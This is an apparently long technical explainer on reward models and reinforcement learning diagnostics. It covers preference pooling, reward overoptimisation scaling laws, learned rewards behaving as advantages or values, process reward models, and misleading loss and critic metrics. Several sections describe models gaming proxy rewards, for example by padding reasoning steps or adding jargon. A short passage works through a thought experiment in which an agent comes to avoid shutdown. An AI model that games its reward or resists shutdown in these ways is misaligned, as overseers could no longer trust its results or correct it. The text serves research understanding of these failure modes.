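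### Pooling people who disagree

Labellers differ in what they want, as well as by random error. A reward model trained without data on who made each comparison has to merge their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning against the other responses in the pool.

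This can reverse the majority's preference between two answers. Suppose a prompt has a brief, a full and a padded answer. Of the labellers, 60% rank them brief, full, padded, and the other 40% rank them full, padded, brief. The brief answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The full answer wins 40% against the brief one and 100% against the padded one, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives a 58% chance that a labeller prefers the full answer to the brief one, but only 40% of labellers do. Without the padded answer in the pool, the brief answer would have scored higher than the full one. Even with unlimited data, the modelled chance of a preference may not be close to the real one.

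The scores also don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 10, users gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But four in five comparisons go against the information, so a response that includes it scores 1.39 points lower than one that leaves it out. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, however many it gets. The scores do put responses in the right order if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response.

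One way to account for disagreement among labellers is to estimate a range of possible scores for each response, with a wide range where labellers disagree. This was tested on data in which some labellers had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which people write to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Using a low point in the estimated range as the score cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the middle of the range raised it to 32%, so the improvement depended on lowering a response's score when labellers disagreed about it.

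### Ten reward models and one question

Benchmarks rank reward models on a single list, but two models near the top are not necessarily interchangeable. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 per model) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

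Average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6 across models. Two versions of the same Skywork model, built on the same base network, averaged −30.4 and −9.3. A threshold chosen for one model therefore can't be reused for another. A cut-off of 0 would accept nearly every token scored by the model with the highest average and nearly none scored by the model with the lowest. These gaps aren't evidence that the models disagree, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its training loss.

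The order of the answers is better evidence, since adding a constant can't change it. One model scored "LOVE" highest, while another from the same developer gave its top score to "freedom". Christian and colleagues also had the models score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that visitors to the website EloEverything had compared in pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The average correlation with the website's visitors was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect this is because training data for harmlessness mentions such groups mainly in responses that labellers rejected.

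Other patterns suggest that the scores reflect things besides human preference. Many words scored badly as answers to both the "best thing ever" and the "worst thing ever" questions. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "worst" question, this held in eight of the ten models even after controlling for how positive the words were.

The visitors to EloEverything don't represent the public, and one-word answers are unlike the responses that labellers usually compare. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much the models would disagree on ordinary chatbot answers, but it shows how they behave where labellers' comparisons give little guidance. In those cases, the choice of base network affected the rankings even after allowing for the models' benchmark positions. A developer who replaces one highly ranked reward model with another may get a different set of accidental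 preferences, which optimisation tends to find.

### Maximising the score

Someone who treats the score as utility will want it to be as high as possible. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested the effect of pushing the score up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of humans and called its score the gold score. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model's responses against one of the smaller models, the proxy. As the proxy score kept rising, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

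With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-*n* sampling: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the runs, and β is unrelated to the β in DPO. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-*n* gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a gold score of only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 responses and confirmed it with 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

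Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both follow bell curves, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will average only 2 points above on the gold score. Responses with higher proxy scores would still have higher gold scores on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must be larger or more frequent among the responses that optimisation favours. The gold score was also the output of a reward model, so the experiment shows one learned score diverging from another.

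Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the standard. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising, to 72%.

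In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Accuracy kept falling with further training. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

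The free constants cause none of this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant always picks the right response, even though its numbers are wrong. With an imperfect proxy, the true reward can rise and then fall, but it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on where the proxy's errors lie.

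A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set only partly predicts how well it will work when another model is optimised against it. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, cites 2025 findings that low prediction error doesn't ensure a good policy after optimisation, and that ranking accuracy predicts the outcome only imperfectly. Developers can collect new judgements on the optimised model's responses and use those judgements to retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, this slows over-optimisation, but each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

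## Is a reward function learned from preferences a reward, a value or an advantage?

A chatbot's reward model usually scores a finished response. Robots and game-playing programs act over many steps, and people often train them by comparing two short clips of behaviour. Training fits a number to each step so that the clips' totals explain people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers call the result a reward function, which is accurate if people judge a clip only by the reward the agent collects during it. If people's choices also depend on where the agent is heading, the fitted numbers may be advantages or values instead, and an agent trained on them may never finish its task.

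### Reward collected or regret

The standard model assumes that people choose between clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a model based on regret. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will split evenly between them.

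Regret is what the agent lost by not acting as well as possible:

regret = V\*(start) − (reward collected + V\*(end))

V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. If the agent starts five steps from the goal, V\*(start) is −5. The clip that approaches the goal ends in a state with value −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other clip ends in a state with value −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regrets in place of returns, the formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip. In a 2022 study, Knox and colleagues found that regret explained a set of real human choices better than partial return did.

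You can also add up regret step by step. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 under the best policy. A step away has an advantage of −2, because it wastes one move and the agent needs another to undo it. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. This gives regrets of 0 and 4 here. For tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues define regret by this sum, so that bad luck doesn't count as a bad decision.

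### How the fit produces an advantage

The training program assigns each step a number, *g*. The loss is lowest when the predicted preferences match how often people prefer each clip. If people choose by regret, those frequencies follow the same formula with advantages in place of *g*, so the advantages give the lowest loss and the program will learn them with enough data. Using the true reward of −1 per step as *g* would predict an even split between the two clips in the grid, which is a bad fit to a 98% preference.

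The calculation is the same whichever model of choice the developers assume. They call *g* a reward because they assumed partial return, and the calculation produces no error when that assumption is wrong. The two models agree in one case, when both clips show complete tasks from the same start with no chance involved. The value at the end is then zero and the value at the start is the same for both clips, so only the reward collected differs.

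### An exact advantage as a reward

The mistake can be harmless, as the example of the robot at the junction shows. The robot can collect 2 on the left or a delayed 5 on the right. Under the best policy, the advantages are −2.5 for turning left and 0 for both turning right and finishing the corridor. A new robot trained with these advantages as its rewards would still learn to turn right.

This works in general because, in every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and any worse action has a negative advantage. The advantages along a route therefore can't total more than 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by choosing a best action every time.

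The advantage is in fact the true reward after potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to each reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such additions never change which policies are best. On the right-hand route, with the discount of 0.9, they total

[0.9Φ(corridor) − Φ(junction)] + 0.9 × [0 − Φ(corridor)] = −Φ(junction)

and on the left they also total −Φ(junction). Every route from the same start changes by the same amount, so the ranking of routes stays the same. Setting Φ to V\*, which is 4.5 at the junction and 5 in the corridor, gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 4.5 = 0 for turning right, 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 for turning left and 5 − 5 = 0 for finishing, which are the advantages above.

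Ng and colleagues singled out this choice of Φ because learning is easy when the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In 100 gridworlds, Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, even when the advantages were estimates. Reinforcement learning isn't strictly needed, since an agent can take the action with the highest advantage. But an auditor could misread the 0 for finishing the corridor as indifference to the 5 at the end.

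### Estimated advantages and the end of the task

If the two clips in every comparison have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's score leaves the difference between their totals unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine the constant. The constant doesn't affect an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state, but it does matter in reinforcement learning, which adds up the scores over however many steps the agent takes.

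In the grid, a step towards the goal should score 0 and a step away −2. If the fit happens to add 1.5 to both, they score 1.5 and −0.5. The agent can then gain 1 on every round trip by stepping back and forth, and it will never finish because reaching the goal would stop these gains. The opposite error causes problems in tasks that should continue indefinitely. If the best steps score −0.5 instead of 0, every further step lowers the agent's total, so it will look for a way to end the task, even if the only way to do so is bad.

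Knox and colleagues used this to make a prediction about loops, which are routes that return to their starting state. The agent will avoid ending the task if any loop has a positive total, and will end it if every loop has a negative total. They tested this in 90 small gridworlds. In 60 of these the best policy ends the task, and in the other 30 it never does. For each gridworld, they generated artificial choices from the regret model, varying the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the clip length (one or two steps) and whether the choices included random error, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, one agent used the fitted function as a reward and another simply took the highest-scoring action.

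The two agents did equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the 75 runs where they differed, 73 matched the prediction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how well the prediction would work elsewhere, because the researchers came up with it while analysing 90 small gridworlds, apparently the same ones used to test it. They also don't know what determines whether a fitted function will have a positive loop, so a developer can't tell in advance which way the bias will go.

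Their remedy is to let some clips run on after the task has ended, with a fixed reward of 0 for each idle step. For example, one clip might show one step to the goal and then one idle step, while another shows two steps towards the goal from farther away. Both are flawless, so people who judge by regret have no preference. If the stray 1.5 is added only to real steps, the clips total 1.5 and 3, and the formula predicts that 82% of people prefer the second. That prediction doesn't match the even split in the data, so training reduces the constant.

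In 30 gridworlds, these extra clips brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, and agents that used the function as a reward did much better. The highest scores still weren't exactly 0, so some arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task remained. Researchers often avoid this problem by making every task last the same number of steps, so that a constant adds the same amount to every route. Knox and colleagues suspect that this restriction is so common partly because results without it are poor.

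### What this means for chatbots

Chatbot training usually maximises the score of one response and ignores the rest of the conversation. If the score is a reward, this is hard to justify, because it amounts to a discount factor of zero. We can't use the preference comparisons to find a better one, since each clip has a single step and so has the same partial return under any discount factor.

Knox and colleagues argue that choosing the response with the highest score makes sense if the score is an advantage. Suppose a user asks how much tax she owes, and the model replies by asking which country she lives in. The reply contains no figure, but a labeller may prefer it because it will make the next answer better. An advantage already includes that later benefit. Interpreting the score this way doesn't change the training code.

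The interpretation matters if a developer wants to add up scores over a conversation. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the comparisons within that prompt, so each prompt's constant is arbitrary and the total could favour long or short conversations. Knox and colleagues ran all their experiments in gridworlds. Their argument shows that training on one response at a time is coherent if chatbot labellers choose by regret, but it doesn't show that they do.

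### When the learned number is a value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar premises. They assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected plus the value of the state where the clip ends. The program again treats people's judgments as sums of rewards, but now assigns a reward to each state instead of each action.

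Suppose a person compares two single steps from state *s*, one leading to state *x* and the other to state *y*. For the person, the difference between them is

[*r*(*s*) + V\*(*x*)] − [*r*(*s*) + V\*(*y*)] = V\*(*x*) − V\*(*y*)

In the fitted model it is

[*r̂*(*s*) + *r̂*(*x*)] − [*r̂*(*s*) + *r̂*(*y*)] = *r̂*(*x*) − *r̂*(*y*)

The best fit makes these equal. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, if the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, then the learned "reward" *r̂* is the value function V\* plus a constant. With longer clips, the result is some mixture of reward and value.

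They show what can follow with a three-state example: a common state with reward 0, a means with reward −1 and an end with reward M. The agent could be a courier who waits at a depot, where a parcel arrives each minute with probability ε. Carrying the parcel gives a reward of −1 per minute. The courier can keep carrying it or hand it over for a reward of M. After handing it over, the courier returns to the depot.

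Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. For each parcel, a courier who always delivers spends an average of 100 minutes waiting, one minute carrying and one minute handing over. That earns 19 every 102 minutes, or about 0.19 per minute, the best possible average. Marklund and colleagues define value relative to this average because the task never ends. A courier with a parcel will collect 19 over the next two minutes, compared with 0.37 in an average two minutes, so carrying a parcel is worth 18.63 more than waiting at the depot.

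| State | True reward per minute | Learned reward, with the depot set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying a parcel | −1 | 18.63 |
| Handing it over | 20 | 19.81 |

Under the learned reward, a courier who keeps the parcel forever receives 18.63 per minute. One who delivers it receives 0.38 per minute on average, because the wait for the next parcel is long. The trained courier will therefore never deliver, and its true reward will be −1 per minute, which is the worst possible result and worse than sitting at the depot.

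This can also happen when the learned reward is a mixture of value and true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value is enough once M is large and ε is small. With the numbers above, the courier stops delivering when value makes up about 6% of the mixture.

Their analysis covers only this example, but they expect similar failures wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They describe a case reported in 2018 from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder. The learned reward was high as the agent moved up, which suggests that it had incorporated value. But an estimated advantage with a positive loop could also keep an agent there, so the case is evidence that such failures happen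 in practice, though it is unclear which mistake caused this one.

They also consider an agent whose users want it to shut down when it has finished. Steps towards shutting down help achieve this, so a learned reward function might reward them. The agent could then earn more reward by repeating those steps than by shutting down. This is a thought experiment, but it shows how an agent could come to avoid shutdown without anyone rewarding it for staying on.

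### Why one mistake is mild and the other severe

Both papers say that people look beyond the reward collected in a clip, but the learned numbers add up differently depending on whether they are values or advantages. A value rewards the agent at every step it spends in a good state, whereas an advantage rewards it for how good each decision is, so it gains nothing by waiting in a state that is only a means to the goal. In the courier's case, the advantage is 0 for delivering the parcel and −1.19 for carrying it another minute, so a courier trained on these numbers would deliver it. Adding a constant to every number would also do no harm, because the task never ends and every policy would gain the same amount per minute.

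In a deterministic environment, a clip's regret equals the value of its starting state minus its bootstrapped return. If two clips begin in the same state, the starting value cancels, so the regret and bootstrapped-return models of choice predict exactly the same choices. The comparisons in Marklund and colleagues' theorem all begin in the same state, so their result would also hold for people who choose by regret. The table shows what a perfect fit to comparisons of single steps would produce, up to a constant.

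| How people judge a step | Where the compared steps start | Numbers attached to | Result of the fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward collected | Different states | Actions | Reward |
| Regret | Different states | Actions | Advantage |
| Reward plus value at the end | Different states | Actions | Value of taking the action |
| Regret, or reward plus value at the end | The same state | States reached | Value of the state |

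Attaching numbers to actions therefore does not by itself prevent the severe outcome. If people judge by reward plus value at the end, the courier would still get more than 17 per minute for keeping the parcel. If people judge by regret but only compare steps from the same state, the data do not determine a constant for each state, and adding that constant could turn an advantage into a value. Knox and colleagues' milder result depends on people subtracting what was possible at the start, and on comparisons between clips with different starts.

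Another pair of clips in Knox and colleagues' paper could help to decide between the two models. Both clips end on the same square with a partial return of −2, but one agent walked towards the goal and the other walked away from it. Their bootstrapped returns are equal, so Marklund and colleagues' model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model again predicts that 98% will prefer the agent that approached the goal. Most people would presumably prefer that agent. But the 2022 human data favoured regret over partial return, so they don't show whether regret also predicts preferences better than bootstrapped return.

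Developers can also avoid treating value as reward by learning the two separately. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that if people choose by bootstrapped return, an agent can still infer their goals, whatever they believe about the future. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, explains that the program fits one function for the rewards within a clip and another for the value of the state where the clip ends. This makes the assumption about human judgement explicit, but the assumption still has to be correct.

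### Scoring the steps of an argument

The same confusion arises with process reward models, which score each step of a language model's reasoning. Developers use them to find mistakes, choose between solutions and train other models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the name covers both models that estimate whether a step is correct and models that estimate the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. Models of the second kind estimate a value.

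Much of the confusion comes from how developers label the training data. Paying people to check every step is expensive, so developers often use a language model to complete the solution several times from each step, then count how many completions reach the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that this applies the principles of a value model to a model meant to judge correctness.

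They used eight completions per step. In the version that worked best, a step counted as wrong only if all eight failed. Suppose the model still reaches the right answer 20% of the time after a flawed step, perhaps because it notices the slip or makes a second error that cancels the first. At least one of the eight completions will succeed 83% of the time, so the flawed step will usually be labeled "correct". If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed, all eight will fail 66% of the time, and the step will then be labeled "wrong". A stronger or weaker model would produce different labels for the same steps.

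Zhang and colleagues trained models on three kinds of labels and tested them in two ways. On ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. In the other test, the model picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers, best of 8 |
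| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rates | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgements | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgements | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. This makes sense if a model trained on success-rate labels learns to estimate value, since value is the right quantity for predicting whether a solution will end in the correct answer. The differences in the last column are small, though, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three models, at 66.2%.

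The gap on ProcessBench depended on difficulty. On school word problems, the model trained on success rates did better than the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On olympiad problems, its F1 was 19.4 against 50.7, and it accepted only 41% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 87% for the other model. One would expect this from labels that mark correct steps as wrong on hard problems. A model trained on success-rate labels from an older public dataset, Math-Shepherd, made the opposite error. It accepted 94% of correct olympiad solutions but found only 7% of the errors.

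Solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning are the most worrying for oversight, because checking the answer won't expose them. Zhang and colleagues found that such solutions became more common as problems got harder. On such cases in ProcessBench, the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels.

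The distinction also determines how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. If three steps each have an independent 0.9 chance of being correct, multiplying the chances gives a 73% chance that all three are. If the scores are values, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the last one already takes the earlier steps into account, so the estimated chance of a right answer is 0.9, and the product, 0.32, has no useful meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the last score worked best for models trained on success rates, while the product or the minimum worked better for the others.

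They improved the labels by keeping only solutions for which the success rates and a language model's judgements placed the error at the same step. Training on the remaining 40% or so of the data gave about the same performance on ProcessBench as training on all of it with the language model's judgements as labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5.

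### Training on step scores

Step scores can do more damage when developers use them as rewards, because reinforcement learning adds them up. Three steps with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 total 2.1. Adding three empty steps at 0.8 each raises the total to 4.5 without bringing the solution any closer. Like the agent that paces back and forth, the model gets more reward by continuing than by finishing.

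*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on process scores produced unnecessary steps and nonsensical text. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to write only thinking steps and never solve the problem. The first paper's remedies cap the scores and keep the total bounded. One of them limits how much the reward can change between neighbouring steps, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Stop Summation* uses a solution's lowest future score instead of the sum, so extra steps can't raise the total.

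If the scores are values, another approach, based on potential shaping, is to reward the model only for the change in score from one step to the next. In the example, the changes are both 0.1, and the empty steps add nothing. This removes the incentive to pad a solution, but a value still doesn't measure correctness, because a flawed step that makes the right answer more likely would still earn a positive reward.

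Some newer work treats the scores as values. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models so that the score partway through a response predicts the score at the end. In ordinary reward models, intermediate scores are mostly noise. When two responses were compared at their halfway points, these scores predicted the eventual winner between 48% and 60% of the time. The new training raised this to 89% for the largest model. Nikulkov cautions that such a score measures the expected outcome once the response continues, "not intrinsic prefix quality".

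Nikulkov tested one of these models, which had 8 billion parameters, on finding errors in ProcessBench, and its average F1 was 44.9. That was the best result among the models he compared that had learned only from final answers, but a much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3. Size explains little of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5.

Other researchers still want a measure of correctness and try to clean the labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model completes the solution. Its method corrects success-rate labels during training, partly using the process reward model's own confidence. This improved average F1 by up to 27 percentage points over training on the uncorrected labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human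 Supervision* (August 2026) still concludes that automatic step labels can be less reliable than judgements by people or language models, although keeping only the labels that different methods agree on helps.

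## Do critics and losses in reinforcement learning show how good a policy is?

Engineers who run reinforcement learning usually monitor the policy loss and often the error of a critic, a second network that estimates value while the policy trains. Neither number reliably shows how good the policy is. Engineers design the policy loss for its gradient, so its size need not track performance, and a falling loss is less informative here than in most machine learning. A critic can fit its training targets well while its predictions are far from the rewards the policy will receive.

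### A loss built for its slope

Take the robot at the junction again, which gets a return of 4.5 for turning right and 2 for turning left. It turns right 60% of the time, so its expected return is 3.5. To improve the policy, the training program needs the slope of the expected return in the policy's parameters. The program usually can't differentiate the environment, but it can differentiate the policy's probabilities π. Since the slope of ln π is the slope of π divided by π,

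slope of Σ π(*a*)R(*a*) = Σ π(*a*) × [slope of ln π(*a*)] × R(*a*)

The right-hand side, called the policy gradient, is an average over actions the policy takes, so the program can estimate it by letting the robot drive. If the policy's only parameter is the logit for turning right, the slope of ln π is 0.4 for a right turn and −0.6 for a left turn. The policy gradient is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.4 × (−0.6) × 2 = 0.6.

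Training software expects a loss to minimise, so programmers write one whose slope is minus the policy gradient:

loss = −average of [R(*a*) × ln π(*a*)]

This loss is 2.11 for the robot's current policy. It is 0 for both the best policy, which always turns right, and the worst, which always turns left, because ln 1 = 0.

OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its Spinning Up course, warns that the slope of the "loss" matches the slope of performance only at the current policy, with data from that policy. After one step, the loss is no longer connected to performance, and driving it towards minus infinity usually ruins the policy. OpenAI advises watching the average return instead, because the loss function "means nothing".

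The robot example shows how such a collapse can happen. Suppose a batch contains 60 right turns and 40 left turns, and the program uses their advantages, +1.0 and −1.5, in place of the returns. The loss starts at −0.24. The robot could also drive into a wall, but it rarely does, and this batch has no example. If a new policy drives into the wall 90% of the time, turns right 10% of the time and turns left once in a billion, the loss on the same batch falls to about −11.

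### Why the loss can stay at zero

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, replaces the logarithm with a ratio. Its surrogate objective is the average of

[π_new(*a*) / π_old(*a*)] × Â(*a*)

where Â is the estimated advantage. PPO also clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to move it far in one update. Many programs normalise the advantages first, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Before the policy changes, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the surrogate is just the mean of the normalised advantages, which is exactly 0.

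The loss can be zero whether the policy is excellent or useless. In the robot's batch, the normalised advantages are 0.82 and −1.22, and they would be the same if every reward were a hundred times smaller. Training continues normally from a loss of zero because the slope is 0.49.

Some people mistake a loss near zero for a fault. In a forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a reply tells a worried user that the model is "definitely" training. The user's logs showed its KL divergence from the reference model rising from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. The formula in the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's popular training library explains the pattern. It divides the policy's probability by a copy of itself that the program treats as a constant, so the ratio is always 1. If the advantages cancel, only the penalty for moving away from the reference model remains in the loss, which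 then rises because the model is changing.

Even a nonzero loss may reflect something irrelevant, such as the lengths of the answers. The same formula averages over tokens, so longer answers count more. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −1. The loss is −(100 − 300)/400 = 0.5. Swapping the lengths makes it −0.5, although the model still got one answer right and one wrong.

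A textbook chapter from Manning treats the mean advantage as little more than a sanity check and recommends using the standard deviation to judge whether the model still has something to learn from. The standard deviation is more useful, but it falls to zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong. *The post-training instrument cluster*, by von Csefalvay, describes how the loss can fall because a model's answers have become uniformly mediocre.

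### What a critic is for

The policy gradient is an average, so estimates from a few actions are noisy. A critic reduces the noise by supplying a baseline, a number that the program subtracts from each return to get the advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the critic for a language model is usually about as large as the model, and that when the critic's predictions drift, the advantages drift too.

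Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average, because the slopes of ln π average to zero: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0. The table shows the program's gradient estimate from a single turn of the robot.

| Baseline | Estimate from a right turn | Estimate from a left turn | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no critic) | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
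| 3.5 (the true value) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 103.5 | −39.6 | 60.9 | 0.6 |

The true value works much better than no critic, but the wrong value of 3.0 removes the noise completely. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) states that, in general, the baseline that minimises the noise is not usually the value that critics learn to predict. It also shows that this baseline can make training slower and less stable over a limited number of steps, so low noise in one update isn't a full measure of usefulness either.

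A very inaccurate critic can still help training a lot as a baseline, so its usefulness there isn't evidence that it predicts rewards accurately. However, many programs also use the critic's predictions in place of rewards further in the future, and errors in those predictions can bias the gradient. A setting called λ controls this, and at λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline.

Critics seem to matter more in some fields than others. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compared PPO, which has a critic, with methods that have none on classical control tasks. PPO did substantially better on all of them except CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

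### Three gaps in simulated robots

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained simulated walking robots with PPO and the related algorithm TRPO. They found gaps between theory and practice in the gradient, the critic and the surrogate.

The algorithms estimated each gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. Ilyas and colleagues computed a much better estimate from ten million steps and measured how well the directions agreed. The agreement was poor, worsened during training, and was sometimes zero or negative, but the robots kept improving. Many small steps in only slightly the right direction can add up, but Ilyas and colleagues did not consider the success explained.

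On new data, the critics had a low error on the loss that trained them, but their predictions were about 50% off the true returns. This happened partly because each training target was the previous critic's prediction plus an estimated advantage. With the discount of 0.99 and λ = 0.95 used here, the weight on actual rewards shrinks by about 6% with every step into the future, so much of the target came from the previous critic's predictions. On the training data, the error against actual returns was also quite small, so an engineer who checked only that data would have missed the problem.

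These critics still helped, since robots trained without any baseline reached just over a tenth of the reward of those trained with the critics. But a baseline fitted to five million steps from the current policy reduced the noise much more than the critics did.

Early in training, changes to the policy that raised the surrogate objective also raised the true reward, but later in training such changes often lowered the true reward. Using far more data for each update largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO. The experiments are old and used networks with two layers of 64 units, so the size of the mismatch between the surrogate and the true reward may not carry over to current systems.

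### Small Bellman error, large value error

Since the true value is usually unknown, engineers often check whether a critic is consistent with itself. The value of a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides:

V(*s*) − [*r* + γV(*s*′)]

The Bellman error is the difference between the critic's prediction for one state and the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. If it is zero everywhere, the critic is exactly right, but a critic with a small Bellman error can still be far off. Suppose the discount γ is 0.99 and every prediction is 100 too high. The current state's prediction is then 100 too high and the discounted prediction for the next state is 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1.

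*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares this critic with one whose predictions are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. The second critic's absolute Bellman error is 0.01 when consecutive predictions are wrong in the same direction and 1.99 when they are wrong in opposite directions. It averages 1, the same as the first critic's, although the second critic is a hundred times more accurate. The paper proves that at this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

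Bellman error is even less reliable when data are missing. Suppose no state ever gives a reward, so every true value is 0, and the data contain only one step, from a first state to a second. If a critic predicts 99 for the first state and 100 for the second, and the discount factor is 0.99, its Bellman error is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. The data include nothing about what follows the second state, so they can't correct these predictions.

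Fujimoto and colleagues tested two training methods on simulated robots. Direct minimisation changes both sides of the equation to reduce the error. Fitted evaluation holds the right-hand side fixed for a while and moves the left-hand side towards it. The table gives their results for a humanoid robot, with the value error shown as a fraction of the average true value. The noisy data came from a policy that acted at random about half the time.

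| Method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct minimisation | Same policy | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Direct minimisation | Noisy policy | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted evaluation | Same policy | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted evaluation | Noisy policy | 483.69 | 0.10 |

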